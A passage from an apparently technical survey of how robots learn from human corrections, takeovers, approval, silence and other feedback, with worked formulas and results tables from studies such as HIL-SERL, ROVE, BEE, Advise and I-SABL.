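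However, the software had access to the true goal of every training example and used it to adjust the values. A household robot that needs corrections to find out where the mug belongs would not have this information. The study also did not use the learned values to control the robot, so it does not show that either source makes a robot better at its task.

### Takeovers as part of trial and error

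The 2024 system HIL-SERL combines takeovers with reinforcement learning on a physical robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training works as follows:

1. A person records a few dozen demonstrations and trains an image classifier to recognise success, which provides the task reward.
2. The robot practises, and the person takes over when it gets into trouble.
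3. The software stores every step in one memory and copies the human steps to a second, which already contains the demonstrations.
4. It trains the robot on equal numbers of steps from the two memories, so the rare corrections don't get lost among thousands of the robot's own steps.

The robot learns from the task reward, so it can improve on the person's movements instead of only copying them. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on tasks such as assembling parts of a computer after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. On average, HIL-SERL succeeded twice as often as imitation learning and worked 1.8 times as fast.

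A teacher who always rescues the robot and finishes the task can mislead such a learner, because the robot receives the full task reward after its own mistake. With a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.97 and 20 steps from the takeover to the end, the state in which the robot got stuck can appear to be worth 5.4. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against frequent long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. If the teacher instead makes a short correction and leaves the robot to finish alone, the robot learns what its own policy can achieve from there.

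Iavorskaia and colleagues counter the problem with a penalty. Their robot starts with a policy that it learned from 20 demonstrations and keeps fixed. A second policy learns a small correction a_res to add to each action:

action = a_base + a_res

When the person takes over, the software trains a_res to approach the difference between the human's action and a_base. It also subtracts a penalty from the rewards of the three steps before the takeover. The penalties are 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the one before that, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Only the first two takeovers in a run lead to penalties, so that the penalties from a nervous teacher don't outweigh the task reward.

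At seven steps a second, the three steps cover 0.43 seconds. A teacher who needs a second to react will be too late to penalize the mistake directly, although reinforcement learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps.

The researchers compared the method with HIL-SERL on five tasks. They tested every policy from the same 50 starting positions and repeated each online training run three times. Training took 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 for the others.

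| Task | Copying 20 demonstrations | Copying 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in a hole, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Fitting a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

HIL-SERL failed on the cable tasks, but it had to learn them from scratch in 45 minutes, less time than Luo and colleagues allowed for any of their tasks. Its failure shows how much training time a starting policy saves, not that HIL-SERL can't learn these tasks. The vent lid has to go in one edge first, because other ways may damage the parts, but the robot often pushed it through the opening instead. The person's takeovers had not taught it what was wrong with this. Counting those attempts as successes would raise HIL-SERL's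 score to 100 percent.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also tested the method on the easy peg task with parts removed. The full version reached 100 percent in 8 minutes. Without the penalty it had reached 92 percent after 30 minutes and still needed regular takeovers, and without copying the human's actions it had reached only 20 percent. At least on this task, the person's actions were more useful than the timing of their takeovers.

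Human effort is harder to compare. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 minutes for the peg and 60 for the cable. At that pace, 20 demonstrations take 6 to 12 minutes, and the person must then watch the robot for up to 45 minutes. Together this takes about as long as recording 100 demonstrations, but the success rates are higher and the person steers the robot for only part of the time.

### Corrections for vision-language-action models

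A large vision-language-action model has already learned something about many tasks, so the people training it usually want to fix particular weaknesses without harming its other skills. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published a method for this, called RECAP, along with its model π∗₀.₆. RECAP trains the model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers.

RECAP first trains a value function to predict how well a run will go from each moment. An action has a positive advantage if it leads to a better outlook than expected. RECAP then labels each training example by whether the action's advantage was positive, except that it labels the expert's corrections as positive without checking them. It trains the model to produce the action given the instruction and the label. When the robot works alone, the software always supplies the positive label, so the robot can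 learn from bad attempts without imitating them.

The robots folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso with a professional machine. Physical Intelligence reports that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Since the robots learned from their own attempts as well as from corrections, these results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

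### When the teacher's rescue is clumsy

Labelling every correction as good works only if people can steer the robot well. *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG, tested this on a humanoid with many-jointed hands. In a takeover, a supervisor stops the robot when it is about to fail, and an operator in a motion-capture suit tries to match its posture before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hands back or repeat the robot's mistake while they get used to its position.

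The software therefore divides each run into the robot's attempt, the operator's adaptation and the actual recovery. It places a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation, so the operator's fumbling counts as part of the failure, and a penalty of 1 on every other step before the end of the task. It then trains a value function that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. If half the runs through a state end with a return of −100, after a good recovery, and half with −500, an ordinary average gives the state a value of −300. If the training weights positive errors nine times as heavily as negative ones, the value is −140, and a clumsy recovery will look poor by comparison.

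The team tested two tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and putting bread into a toaster (30 trials). Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at the toaster. The team also trained a policy with HG-DAgger, a method that copies all the takeovers. This policy did worse on both tasks than the one trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated the way its operators had.

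*ROVE* also tried moving the penalty to the beginning of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery. With otherwise identical settings, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65 to 50 percent, a difference of three trials out of 20. That is too few to be sure of the effect, but it fits the poor result of copying everything.

Better controls can make takeovers less clumsy. When an operator takes over a robot hand, the hand normally jumps to match the operator's fingers and may drop what it is holding. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the robot's fingers follow only the changes in the operator's hand since the takeover, so the robot hand stays still until the operator moves. They report 87.5 percent fewer failed grasps than with a direct takeover. Across three long tasks, a robot trained on the resulting corrections also did 19 percent better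 on average than one trained on ordinary remote-control data.

### Corrections that are reliable in some directions only

A person's corrections can be precise in some respects and careless in others. Someone guiding a robot arm to put a plug into a socket has to get the plug's position right, but may hold the arm's elbow differently every time. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this on a robot arm plugging in a phone charger. The spread of the human corrections was about three times as large for the most variable of the arm's seven joints as for the most consistent.

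Their system trains a model to predict how a person would change the action that the vision-language-action model proposes, and how much such changes vary in each of the D dimensions of the action. During reinforcement learning, it limits the robot's average squared deviation from the predicted correction, with each dimension divided by its variance:

ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the robot's action in dimension i, âᵢ is the predicted human action and σᵢ is the predicted spread. If σ is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, a deviation of 0.15 adds 2.25 to the sum for the first joint and 0.25 for the second. The robot therefore has to follow the person closely where corrections agree, but can look for a better action where they differ.

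On each real task, the robot had 90 runs to learn from, including 20 that the researchers recorded beforehand as corrections. The table shows success rates from three rounds of 20 trials. RLT is a rival method that learns from takeovers without distinguishing between dimensions.

| Task | Model before corrections | RLT | BEE | Steps under human control, RLT | Steps under human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
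| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

For the charger and the cloth, the rates cover only the final, precise part of the task. BEE's lead is also partly due to the small number of runs. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 97 percent on the charger. A person still controlled the robot for nearly two thirds of the cloth training.

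Plain copying also did harm here, as the charger model's success rate fell from 90 to 63 percent when Zhao and colleagues trained it to imitate the operator's corrections. HIL-SERL scored 0 on the snack packet task, with an operator in control more than 90 percent of the time, but it had to learn the task without a pretrained model and in far too few runs.

Consistent corrections can still be wrong. An operator who always swings the arm wide out of habit will produce a small spread, and the robot will have to follow the habit closely. Corrections from a second operator would reveal the habit by increasing the spread.

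### Replacing some of the takeovers

Much of a teacher's time goes into runs in which nothing dangerous happens but the robot gets nowhere. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a program to recognise such runs and rescue the robot in place of the person. It estimates the value V of the robot's situation, from 0 to 1, and adds up how far recent progress fell short of an expected rate ε:

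risk = (1 − V) Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and γ makes older steps count for less. Suppose ε is 0.02, γ is 0.9 and the value has not changed for three steps. If the value is 0.3, the risk is 0.7 × 0.054, which is 0.038. If the value is 0.9, the risk is only 0.005, because a robot that has almost finished may just be lining up a part. When the risk gets too high, the program searches its memory for a similar situation in an earlier takeover and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it.

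Deng and colleagues added the program to HIL-SERL and trained a robot arm on five tasks: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 percent, the reported 57 percent reduction. The success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent, which they describe as an improvement of 8.6 percent (relative to 81). With 20 test runs per task, this is seven more successes in 100 runs, which could be chance. The evidence for the reduction in takeovers is stronger, since it appeared on all five tasks.

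The 14.6 percent does not include the earlier takeovers in the program's memory, or the work of collecting runs to train its estimate of value. For a single task, this preparation might take more work than it saves. The program is also limited by what people did in those takeovers. If they always rescued the robot by backing away from the laptop, the program will do the same, and it can do little about a kind of failure that nobody has rescued the robot from before.

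*HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collects corrections without running the robot. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper that carries a camera, while the robot's policy uses the same images to predict how it would move. The software computes a score by taking the average distance between ten predictions and the person's movement, then subtracting half the average distance among the predictions. If the predictions are 6 centimetres from the person's movement on average and 2 centimetres from each other, the score is 5. A high score means the predictions differ from the person's movement, and the person then records another demonstration from that point.

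Han and colleagues report that they collected data 5.63 times as fast as with takeovers on a real robot and got better results on a table-clearing task. But the camera records only the situations the person gets into, not those the robot's own mistakes would lead to.

### Checking a takeover log

A falling takeover rate, like a falling number of requests, is a good sign only if failures fall too. Otherwise, the teacher may have become more tolerant or stopped watching. The simplest check is to let the robot work without help at regular intervals and count its failures.

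Over-cautious takeovers are harder to spot, because nobody sees what the robot would have done. If the log contains the path the robot had planned, an engineer can replay it in a simulator. If, say, 15 of 40 planned paths turn out to be safe, the robot should not treat a takeover as proof of a mistake, and the teacher could practise waiting a little longer where a mistake would do no damage.

When a person takes over from the robot clumsily, it shows in the first seconds. If the arm regularly stops or reverses in those seconds, the engineer should leave them out of any data the robot copies. A robot that has already learned from them will hesitate where its teachers used to take over, even when nothing is in the way.

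The log should also record the teacher's time in minutes. A person who steers the robot for 15 percent of a two-hour session does so for 18 minutes, but if they must be ready to take over at any moment, the session takes two hours of their time.

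## Finding out what a person's signals mean

An engineer reading a feedback log has to decide what each signal meant. Najar and Chetouani note that in most systems that take advice, the designer fixes the interpretation beforehand. For example, pressing +1 means approval, and silence means nothing. If the designer guessed wrong, more feedback only reinforces the robot's mistake. The robot can avoid some of these mistakes by learning what the signals mean.

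### Approval as a claim that may be wrong

The simplest doubt is about noise, since a teacher who means "right" will sometimes press "wrong". Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, don't turn a press into a number to add to the reward. Their algorithm, Advise, treats it as a claim that the last action was right or wrong, and assumes that such claims are true with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is correct is

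P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that the action is correct is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If the teacher is right only 60 percent of the time, the probability is 0.69, so a robot that assumes C = 0.8 would be wrong about nearly a third of the actions it considers 94 percent certain to be correct. With C = 0.6, an action needs seven more approvals than disapprovals to reach 94 percent. A correct action takes about 35 labels on average to get there, compared with three or four when C is 0.8.

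Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals counts, so 12 approvals and 10 disapprovals also give 0.94. But a teacher who is right 80 percent of the time would have less than a 1 percent chance of criticising a correct action at least 10 times out of 22. A record this mixed is a sign that the assumed C is too high.

When only one action can be correct, criticism of one action also counts in favour of the others. Suppose the shelf has two more approvals than disapprovals, and the teacher has not commented on the dishwasher or on leaving the mug. With C = 0.8, the probability that the shelf is correct is 0.89. If the teacher then calls the dishwasher wrong once, that probability rises to 0.93.

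Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those the robot has learned from the task reward and rescales the result. This assumes that the action the teacher prefers also earns the most task reward. Suppose the robot's experience gives leaving the mug a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest between the other two actions. If the teacher twice approves of leaving it, the combined probability of leaving the mug is only 0.14, so the robot will still usually clear it away.

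Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the teacher. The table shows how much more reward each method earned than a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum. "Perfect" feedback followed every move and was always right. "Moderate" feedback followed half the moves and was right 80 percent of the time.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
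|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Action biasing and control sharing, which had done best in Knox and Stone's comparison, both have settings that depend on the size of the task as well as on the teacher. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to more than 33,000 states without changing the settings, Advise still helped, but the other three methods made almost no difference.

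The comparison favours Advise, because the simulated teacher made the kind of random error that the algorithm assumes, and the algorithm was given the true value of C. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that a later study validated the approach with human trainers. But real errors are not always random. If an owner wrongly believes that a mug is dishwasher-safe, ten approvals repeat the same mistake, yet with C = 0.8 the formula gives odds of about a million to one that the owner is right.

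### Measuring how reliable a teacher is

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare. At C = 1.0, Advise treats even a single mistaken press as proof, and the robot may never get a second press that contradicts it.

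Overestimating a trainer's reliability does more damage if the trainer is wrong more often than right. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulated eight trainers whose labels were right between 20 and 90 percent of the time. A learner that estimated how often each trainer was right clearly beat both a learner that assumed 80 percent for everyone and one without feedback. A trainer who is always wrong, probably from confusing the two feedback buttons, is as useful as one who is always right, provided the learner knows it.

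An engineer can measure C by having the robot make moves that are known to be right or wrong and asking the teacher to judge them. If the teacher judges 16 of 20 correctly, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. With 80 correct out of 100, the interval narrows to 0.71 to 0.87. C can also change during a session. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes a person's exhaustion among the conditions that feedback depends on, so a test at the start is weak evidence of C's value in the second hour.

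### What silence means

Advise learns nothing about the teacher's wishes when the teacher is silent. Yet some people praise good moves and ignore bad ones, as many dog trainers do, while others only speak up when something is wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe these habits with two numbers. A teacher who thinks an action is correct stays silent with probability μ₊, and one who thinks it is wrong stays silent with probability μ₋. If teachers misjudge an action with probability ε, then

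P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A teacher who mostly gives praise might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This teacher is silent after 14 percent of correct actions and 86 percent of wrong ones. If the robot puts a mug in the dishwasher and hears nothing, the probability that this was correct falls from 0.5 to 0.14. If the teacher mostly criticises instead, with μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.1, the same silence raises the probability to 0.86. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence leaves the probability at 0.5.

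The robot can learn a teacher's feedback habits from situations where it already knows the right action. Suppose explicit feedback has established that mugs belong on the shelf. If the teacher then says nothing after two of ten correct placements and eight of ten wrong ones, silence is probably criticism. The robot can then interpret silence the same way when it learns where bowls go.

Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that arrived from different sides of the screen. They classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the person responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

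| Habit | Volunteers, 227 sessions | Paid online workers, 519 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 41% | 86% |
| Mostly praises | 55% | 11% |
| Mostly criticises | 3% | 1% |
| Rarely responds | 1% | 2% |

The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, which probably explains much of the difference. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow had no significant effect on the workers' habits. A designer therefore can't choose one meaning for silence that suits everybody, and the teacher's background is probably a better predictor of what silence means than the robot's appearance.

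Two experiments with the volunteers compared learning algorithms. In the first, an algorithm called SABL treated presses as claims and ignored silence. It learned the complete task in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that averaged the presses as numbers. One of those two also ignored silence, so ignoring silence doesn't explain SABL's advantage over it. SABL counted only the last press after each move, which let people correct a mistaken press, while the other two added up all the presses.

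The second experiment directly tested whether interpreting silence helps. I-SABL, which infers the teacher's habit, learned the complete task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for SABL. The volunteers in this experiment had more experience with dogs and mostly gave praise, so their silence was more informative than the online workers' would have been. In both experiments, the results exclude the roughly four in ten participants who never finished training a dog.

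A simulation shows how much assuming the wrong habit slows learning. The learner had to find out which of 192 policies a simulated teacher was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps the learner needed.

| Teacher's habit | Learner infers the habit | Learner ignores silence | Learner assumes the right habit | Learner assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
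| Mostly criticises | 76 | 191 | 51 | Failed in most runs |

Inferring the teacher's habit worked almost as well as knowing it. With the critical teacher, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals because it treated silence after correct moves as approval.

The model assumes that a person's habits stay the same. In the first volunteer experiment, the habit was the same in both halves of 85 percent of sessions. But one participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only some as the dog got better. Silence after a correct move then became normal, and a robot that still counted it as criticism would become less certain of what it had learned.

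A teacher's absence does the same harm faster. With the praising teacher described above, one approval multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 19, and each silence divides them by about 6. If the teacher praises the robot once for putting a mug on the shelf and then leaves the room, the robot will think the shelf is probably wrong after putting two more mugs there. The robot should learn from silence, as from a lack of takeovers, only when someone is watching.

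### Praise as a message

As earlier sections described, a robot that tries to collect as much praise as possible can end up going in circles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used such loops to find out what people expect a learner to do with a reward. Someone who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid rewarding loops, while someone who uses them to say "that was right" has no need to.

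Participants had to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged one move by each of 24 dogs, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then checked whether a dog could combine these moves into a loop with positive total feedback.

With feedback from 36 of the 39 people, a dog could gain a net reward by repeating a loop. This check used participants' own answers about which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing, so it did not depend on the researchers' scale. One six-step loop, which led up the path and back to the start through the garden, earned an average of 1.20. Changing the scale's labels to only physical rewards and punishments, or only spoken ones, made no difference, as at least one loop gave a net reward for 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of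 40 in the other.

People might have judged single moves differently if they had followed one dog over time, so in a second experiment participants trained a dog that improved according to a script. After the dog had followed the path perfectly for two days, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the loop earned 0.19, not significantly different from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path was still clearly positive, at about 0.43 per step.

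These loops don't prove that people mean to communicate. Someone who gives treats as incentives but doesn't foresee the dog walking in circles would give the same feedback, and the scripted dogs did not exploit the loops during learning. A third set of experiments therefore had people train real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward. From all three sets, Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, report something similar about how people punish each other. People expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

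A robot that maximises reward can end up repeating the same moves to collect more of it, whatever the person meant by the feedback. Ho and colleagues calculated what such a learner would do with each person's feedback from the first experiment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the feedback of 38 of the 39 people would lead it back to a square it had already visited. When Griffith and colleagues added infrequent or unreliable feedback from their simulated teacher to the reward, Pac-Man went back and forth between two squares until the ghost approached.

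Reading each reward as "this action was right" solves the problem for only some teachers. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. They seem to have been marking where the dog was allowed to be. Given their feedback, Advise would count steps in both directions along the path as right, and the dog would wander. It could still learn to stay out of the garden, but it would need other information, such as a task reward for reaching the house, to know where to go.

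### Learning the task and the words together

A robot could consider two readings of a reward, "this step is right" and "this place is allowed", and keep the one that better explains what the teacher does. The same idea works for signals that have no agreed meaning, such as words in a language the robot doesn't know. Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) and Grizou and colleagues (2013) studied robots that learn a task and the meaning of the teacher's signals at the same time.

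The robot can learn the task and the meaning of the teacher's words together, even though it needs each to work out the other, because a wrong guess about the task makes the teacher seem to use the words inconsistently. Suppose the robot is carrying a mug through the kitchen and doesn't know whether to take it to the shelf or the dishwasher. It makes 20 moves, and the teacher says "pilu" after ten of them and "tako" after the other ten. For each possible task, the robot works out which of its moves would have been correct.

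| Word | Correct moves if the task is "shelf" | Correct moves if the task is "dishwasher" |
|---|---|---|
| "pilu" (10 times) | 9 | 5 |
| "tako" (10 times) | 1 | 5 |

If the mug belongs on the shelf, "pilu" follows correct moves 9 times in 10 and "tako" follows wrong ones just as often, so reading "pilu" as "right" and "tako" as "wrong" fits 18 of the 20 messages. If the mug belongs in the dishwasher, the words are unrelated to whether a move was correct, and that reading and its opposite each fit 10.

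To compare the tasks, let C be the probability that a message fits the reading "pilu means right". Values below 0.5 cover the case in which "pilu" means "wrong", so the robot doesn't have to decide on the meaning first. If all values of C from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence of n messages, k of which fit, is

1 / [(n + 1) × (number of ways to choose k items from n)]

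For "shelf", this is 1/(21 × 190), or about 1 in 4,000. For "dishwasher", it is 1/(21 × 184,756), or about 1 in 3.9 million. The figure for "shelf" is 972 times as large, so if the two tasks were equally likely at the start, the probability of "shelf" rises to 99.9 percent. The robot has also learned that "pilu" almost certainly means "right". With ten messages instead of 20, nine fitting "shelf" and five fitting "dishwasher", the probability of "shelf" would be 96 percent.

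The robot should also consider that the words might have nothing to do with right and wrong. A teacher who chose between them at random would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of producing this sequence. "Shelf" explains the words far better than chance, and "dishwasher" does worse. If no task did clearly better than chance, the teacher might be using the words for something else, such as "left" and "right". Najar and Chetouani cite work by Grizou and colleagues as an example of spoken instructions that name the next action, so a robot may need to include such meanings among its hypotheses.

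### When the meaning can't be recovered

The method fails if every move that is correct for one task is wrong for the other. Suppose the robot is in a corridor with the shelf at the left end and the dishwasher at the right, and it can only move left or right. The teacher says "pilu" after each move to the left and "tako" after each move to the right. The robot can't tell whether the mug belongs on the shelf and "pilu" means "correct", or the mug belongs in the dishwasher and "pilu" means "wrong".

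Both explanations fit all the messages, and a thousand more messages would fit both equally well. Mistakes by the teacher don't help tell them apart either, because a message that contradicts one explanation also contradicts the other. In the formula, if k of the n messages fit one task, n − k fit the other, and there are as many ways to choose k items from n as to choose n − k.

When the words are ordinary ones, the designer avoids the problem by assuming that "right" means right more often than not. When they are unknown, the robot needs to make a move that is either right under both tasks or wrong under both. For example, stopping in the middle of the corridor for no reason is wrong wherever the mug belongs, so the word the robot hears next probably means "wrong". The robot can then learn from all the earlier messages too. Steering around a chair also works, because it is correct under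 every task.

An engineer can check for this before teaching starts by listing the correct moves for each pair of possible tasks. If the correct moves for two tasks differ at every step, the robot needs an extra move or one signal with an agreed meaning. Even one place where the correct moves match is enough in principle, but if the robot rarely visits it, learning what the signals mean will take a long time.

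### Faces and brain signals

People also react to robots without meaning to teach them. Metz and colleagues describe a common distinction between explicit feedback, which people give consciously, and implicit feedback, which includes facial expressions and remarks not directed at the robot. Implicit feedback is appealing because it takes people no extra effort. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that constantly collecting feedback from people can be expensive or impractical.

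A robot has to learn what a raised eyebrow means from examples, because nobody can specify it in advance. One way is to record people's faces while they watch a robot whose successes and failures are already known, and train a network to predict the outcome from the reaction. The network can then judge reactions to a new task. This is easier than learning the task and the meaning of the reactions together, because the designer already knows the task during training. But it assumes that people react to the new task as they did to the old one, and someone who laughed when a game character crashed may not laugh when a robot breaks a mug.

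The 2025 studies of brain signals mentioned earlier follow a similar plan. An error-detecting network's accuracy can be misleading, because the reliability of its alarms also depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. If the network detects 80 percent of errors and raises a false alarm after 20 percent of correct moves, most of its alarms will be false whenever the robot makes mistakes on fewer than 20 percent of its moves.

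| Share of moves that are errors | Alarms that follow a real error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

The network is 80 percent accurate in every row, but as the robot improves, most of the network's alarms become false. In the last row, a network that never raised an alarm would be 95 percent accurate. Anyone judging such a system should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, measured on people whose recordings were not used in training.

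The robot's software can correct for this. If half the moves in the training data were errors, an estimated error probability of 0.8 means that the signal is four times as likely after an error as after a correct move. If the robot errs on only 5 percent of its moves, the same signal means that the probability of an error is 0.17. The reward formula that Kim and colleagues used, r + α(0.5 − p), lowers the reward when the error probability p is 0.8 and raises it when p is 0.17. Without the correction, the robot would be penalized for a move that was probably fine.

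*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* distinguishes three places where the software can use the estimate, namely the reward, the Q-values and the policy. Policy shaping suits such weak evidence because the robot can wait until several reactions to the same action agree. Three alarms and no quiet responses would multiply the odds of an error by 64, but only if the detector's mistakes are independent. They are not independent if, for example, the person always frowns when concentrating and so sets off the same false alarm every time.

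It is also hard to know what a person is reacting to. The owner may smile at a message on their phone just as the robot drops a spoon. An engineer can test this by pairing the recorded reactions with the robot's movements from a different run. If the network seems to predict the outcomes just as well, it has learned from something other than people's reactions to the robot, such as how tense they look towards the end of every session.

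## Comparing, choosing and combining kinds of feedback

Even a robot that interprets every signal correctly will learn slowly if its teacher uses an unsuitable kind of feedback. For example, a person who can't steer a robot arm will do badly when taking over control, but may be an excellent judge of the robot's own attempts. The table compares the main kinds of feedback. The effort entries are rough because effort also depends on the interface and the task.

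| Feedback | What the teacher must be able to do | Effort per message | What the message can convey | Dependence on the robot's current behaviour | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | Judge an action soon after it happens | One press, but constant watching | Whether an action was good | High: the robot must first try the action | Mediocre work earns praise |
| Answer to an action request | Name or show the right action | From a word to a full demonstration, plus an interruption | The right action in one state | Medium: the robot chooses the state | Robot never asks about its confident mistakes |
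| Disambiguation | Recognise the right action in a short list | One choice, plus an interruption | Which listed action is best | High: the robot draws up the list | Right action is not on the list |
| State preference | Recognise a good result | A word or a click | The desired result, but not the method | Low: the teacher can arrange the scene | Robot gets there in a harmful way |
| Comparison of trajectories | Tell which movement is better | Watching both movements | How much different features matter | Medium: the software can generate the movements | Features omit what the person cares about |
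| Review of a recording | Find the mistake afterwards | About as long as the recording | Which actions were good or bad, including untried ones | High: the robot must act first | Damage has already happened |
| Push or takeover | Steer the robot, and react in time | Physical effort and constant readiness | A better way to continue | High: the robot must first go wrong | Robot copies late or clumsy steering |

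### Three teaching problems

Suppose a robot arm with seven joints has to pour tea. Its owner sees at once when tea splashes but couldn't steer the arm smoothly enough to pour a cup. This rules out takeovers, and also action requests that call for a demonstration. Celemin and colleagues say one advantage of interactive teaching is that people who demonstrate a task badly can still teach it. The owner could score each pour, which takes half as long as watching two to compare them. But scores drift as people's standards rise, and comparisons avoid this because the owner judges both pours by the same standard.

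In *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, Bıyık (2025) calls demonstrations unreliable even in driving, but adds that comparisons still need a lot of data. Bıyık proposes comparative language as one remedy. A remark such as "pour more slowly" shows the robot how a better movement would differ, while a plain choice shows only which movement the person prefers.

When mistakes would do serious harm, the teacher needs to give feedback before the robot acts. In an invented example, a robot carrying full mugs would spill tea on a laptop on 2 of every 100 trips. With a human reward or a review, the robot would learn of a spill only afterwards. If asking for help prevents three quarters of these spills, 0.5 remain per 100 trips, all on trips when the robot was confident. If a teacher with a hand on the controls stops four fifths of those, one spill remains per 1,000 trips. The robot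 can also describe what it might do and ask in advance whether that would be acceptable.

Only the members of a household know how they like things done. For a rule such as where rinsed mugs go, an action label is probably the best feedback, because the owner can say "shelf" in a second and a mistake does little harm. The owner may find it harder to say how fast the robot should move or how close it should come to the sofa, so comparisons suit these questions better. If the owner tidies the kitchen every evening anyway, each tidy kitchen provides a state preference with no extra effort, but the robot can't learn from it how fast to move.

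### Every message as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one account that covers nearly all of these channels. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the teacher tends to choose options with higher rewards. An engineer has to specify the set C of options that the teacher could have chosen, and a rule ψ, the grounding function, that translates each option into a trajectory the robot can evaluate. The probability that the teacher chooses option c is then

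P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward the teacher has in mind, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is the softmax choice rule with its scale β written out. A teacher with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost never errs. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only that a teacher's choices fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average, the softmax rule is the distribution we get by adding no other assumptions about those choices.

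In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories shown, and ψ maps each to itself. Suppose the owner is initially equally likely to be careful or hurried, and picks the route that takes 4 seconds longer but stays 50 centimetres farther from the laptop. With the values used earlier, this route is worth 1 more than the direct one to a careful owner and 1 less to a hurried one. With β = 2, the choice raises the probability that the owner is careful to 0.88.

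A correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have made, including no push at all. The grounding function bends the planned trajectory to pass through the position the person pushed the arm to. Suppose the owner can push the arm 0, 25, 50 or 75 centimetres away from the laptop, and each 25-centimetre step adds 2 seconds. A step is worth 0.5 to a careful owner and −0.5 to a hurried one. With β = 2, the rule gives these probabilities.

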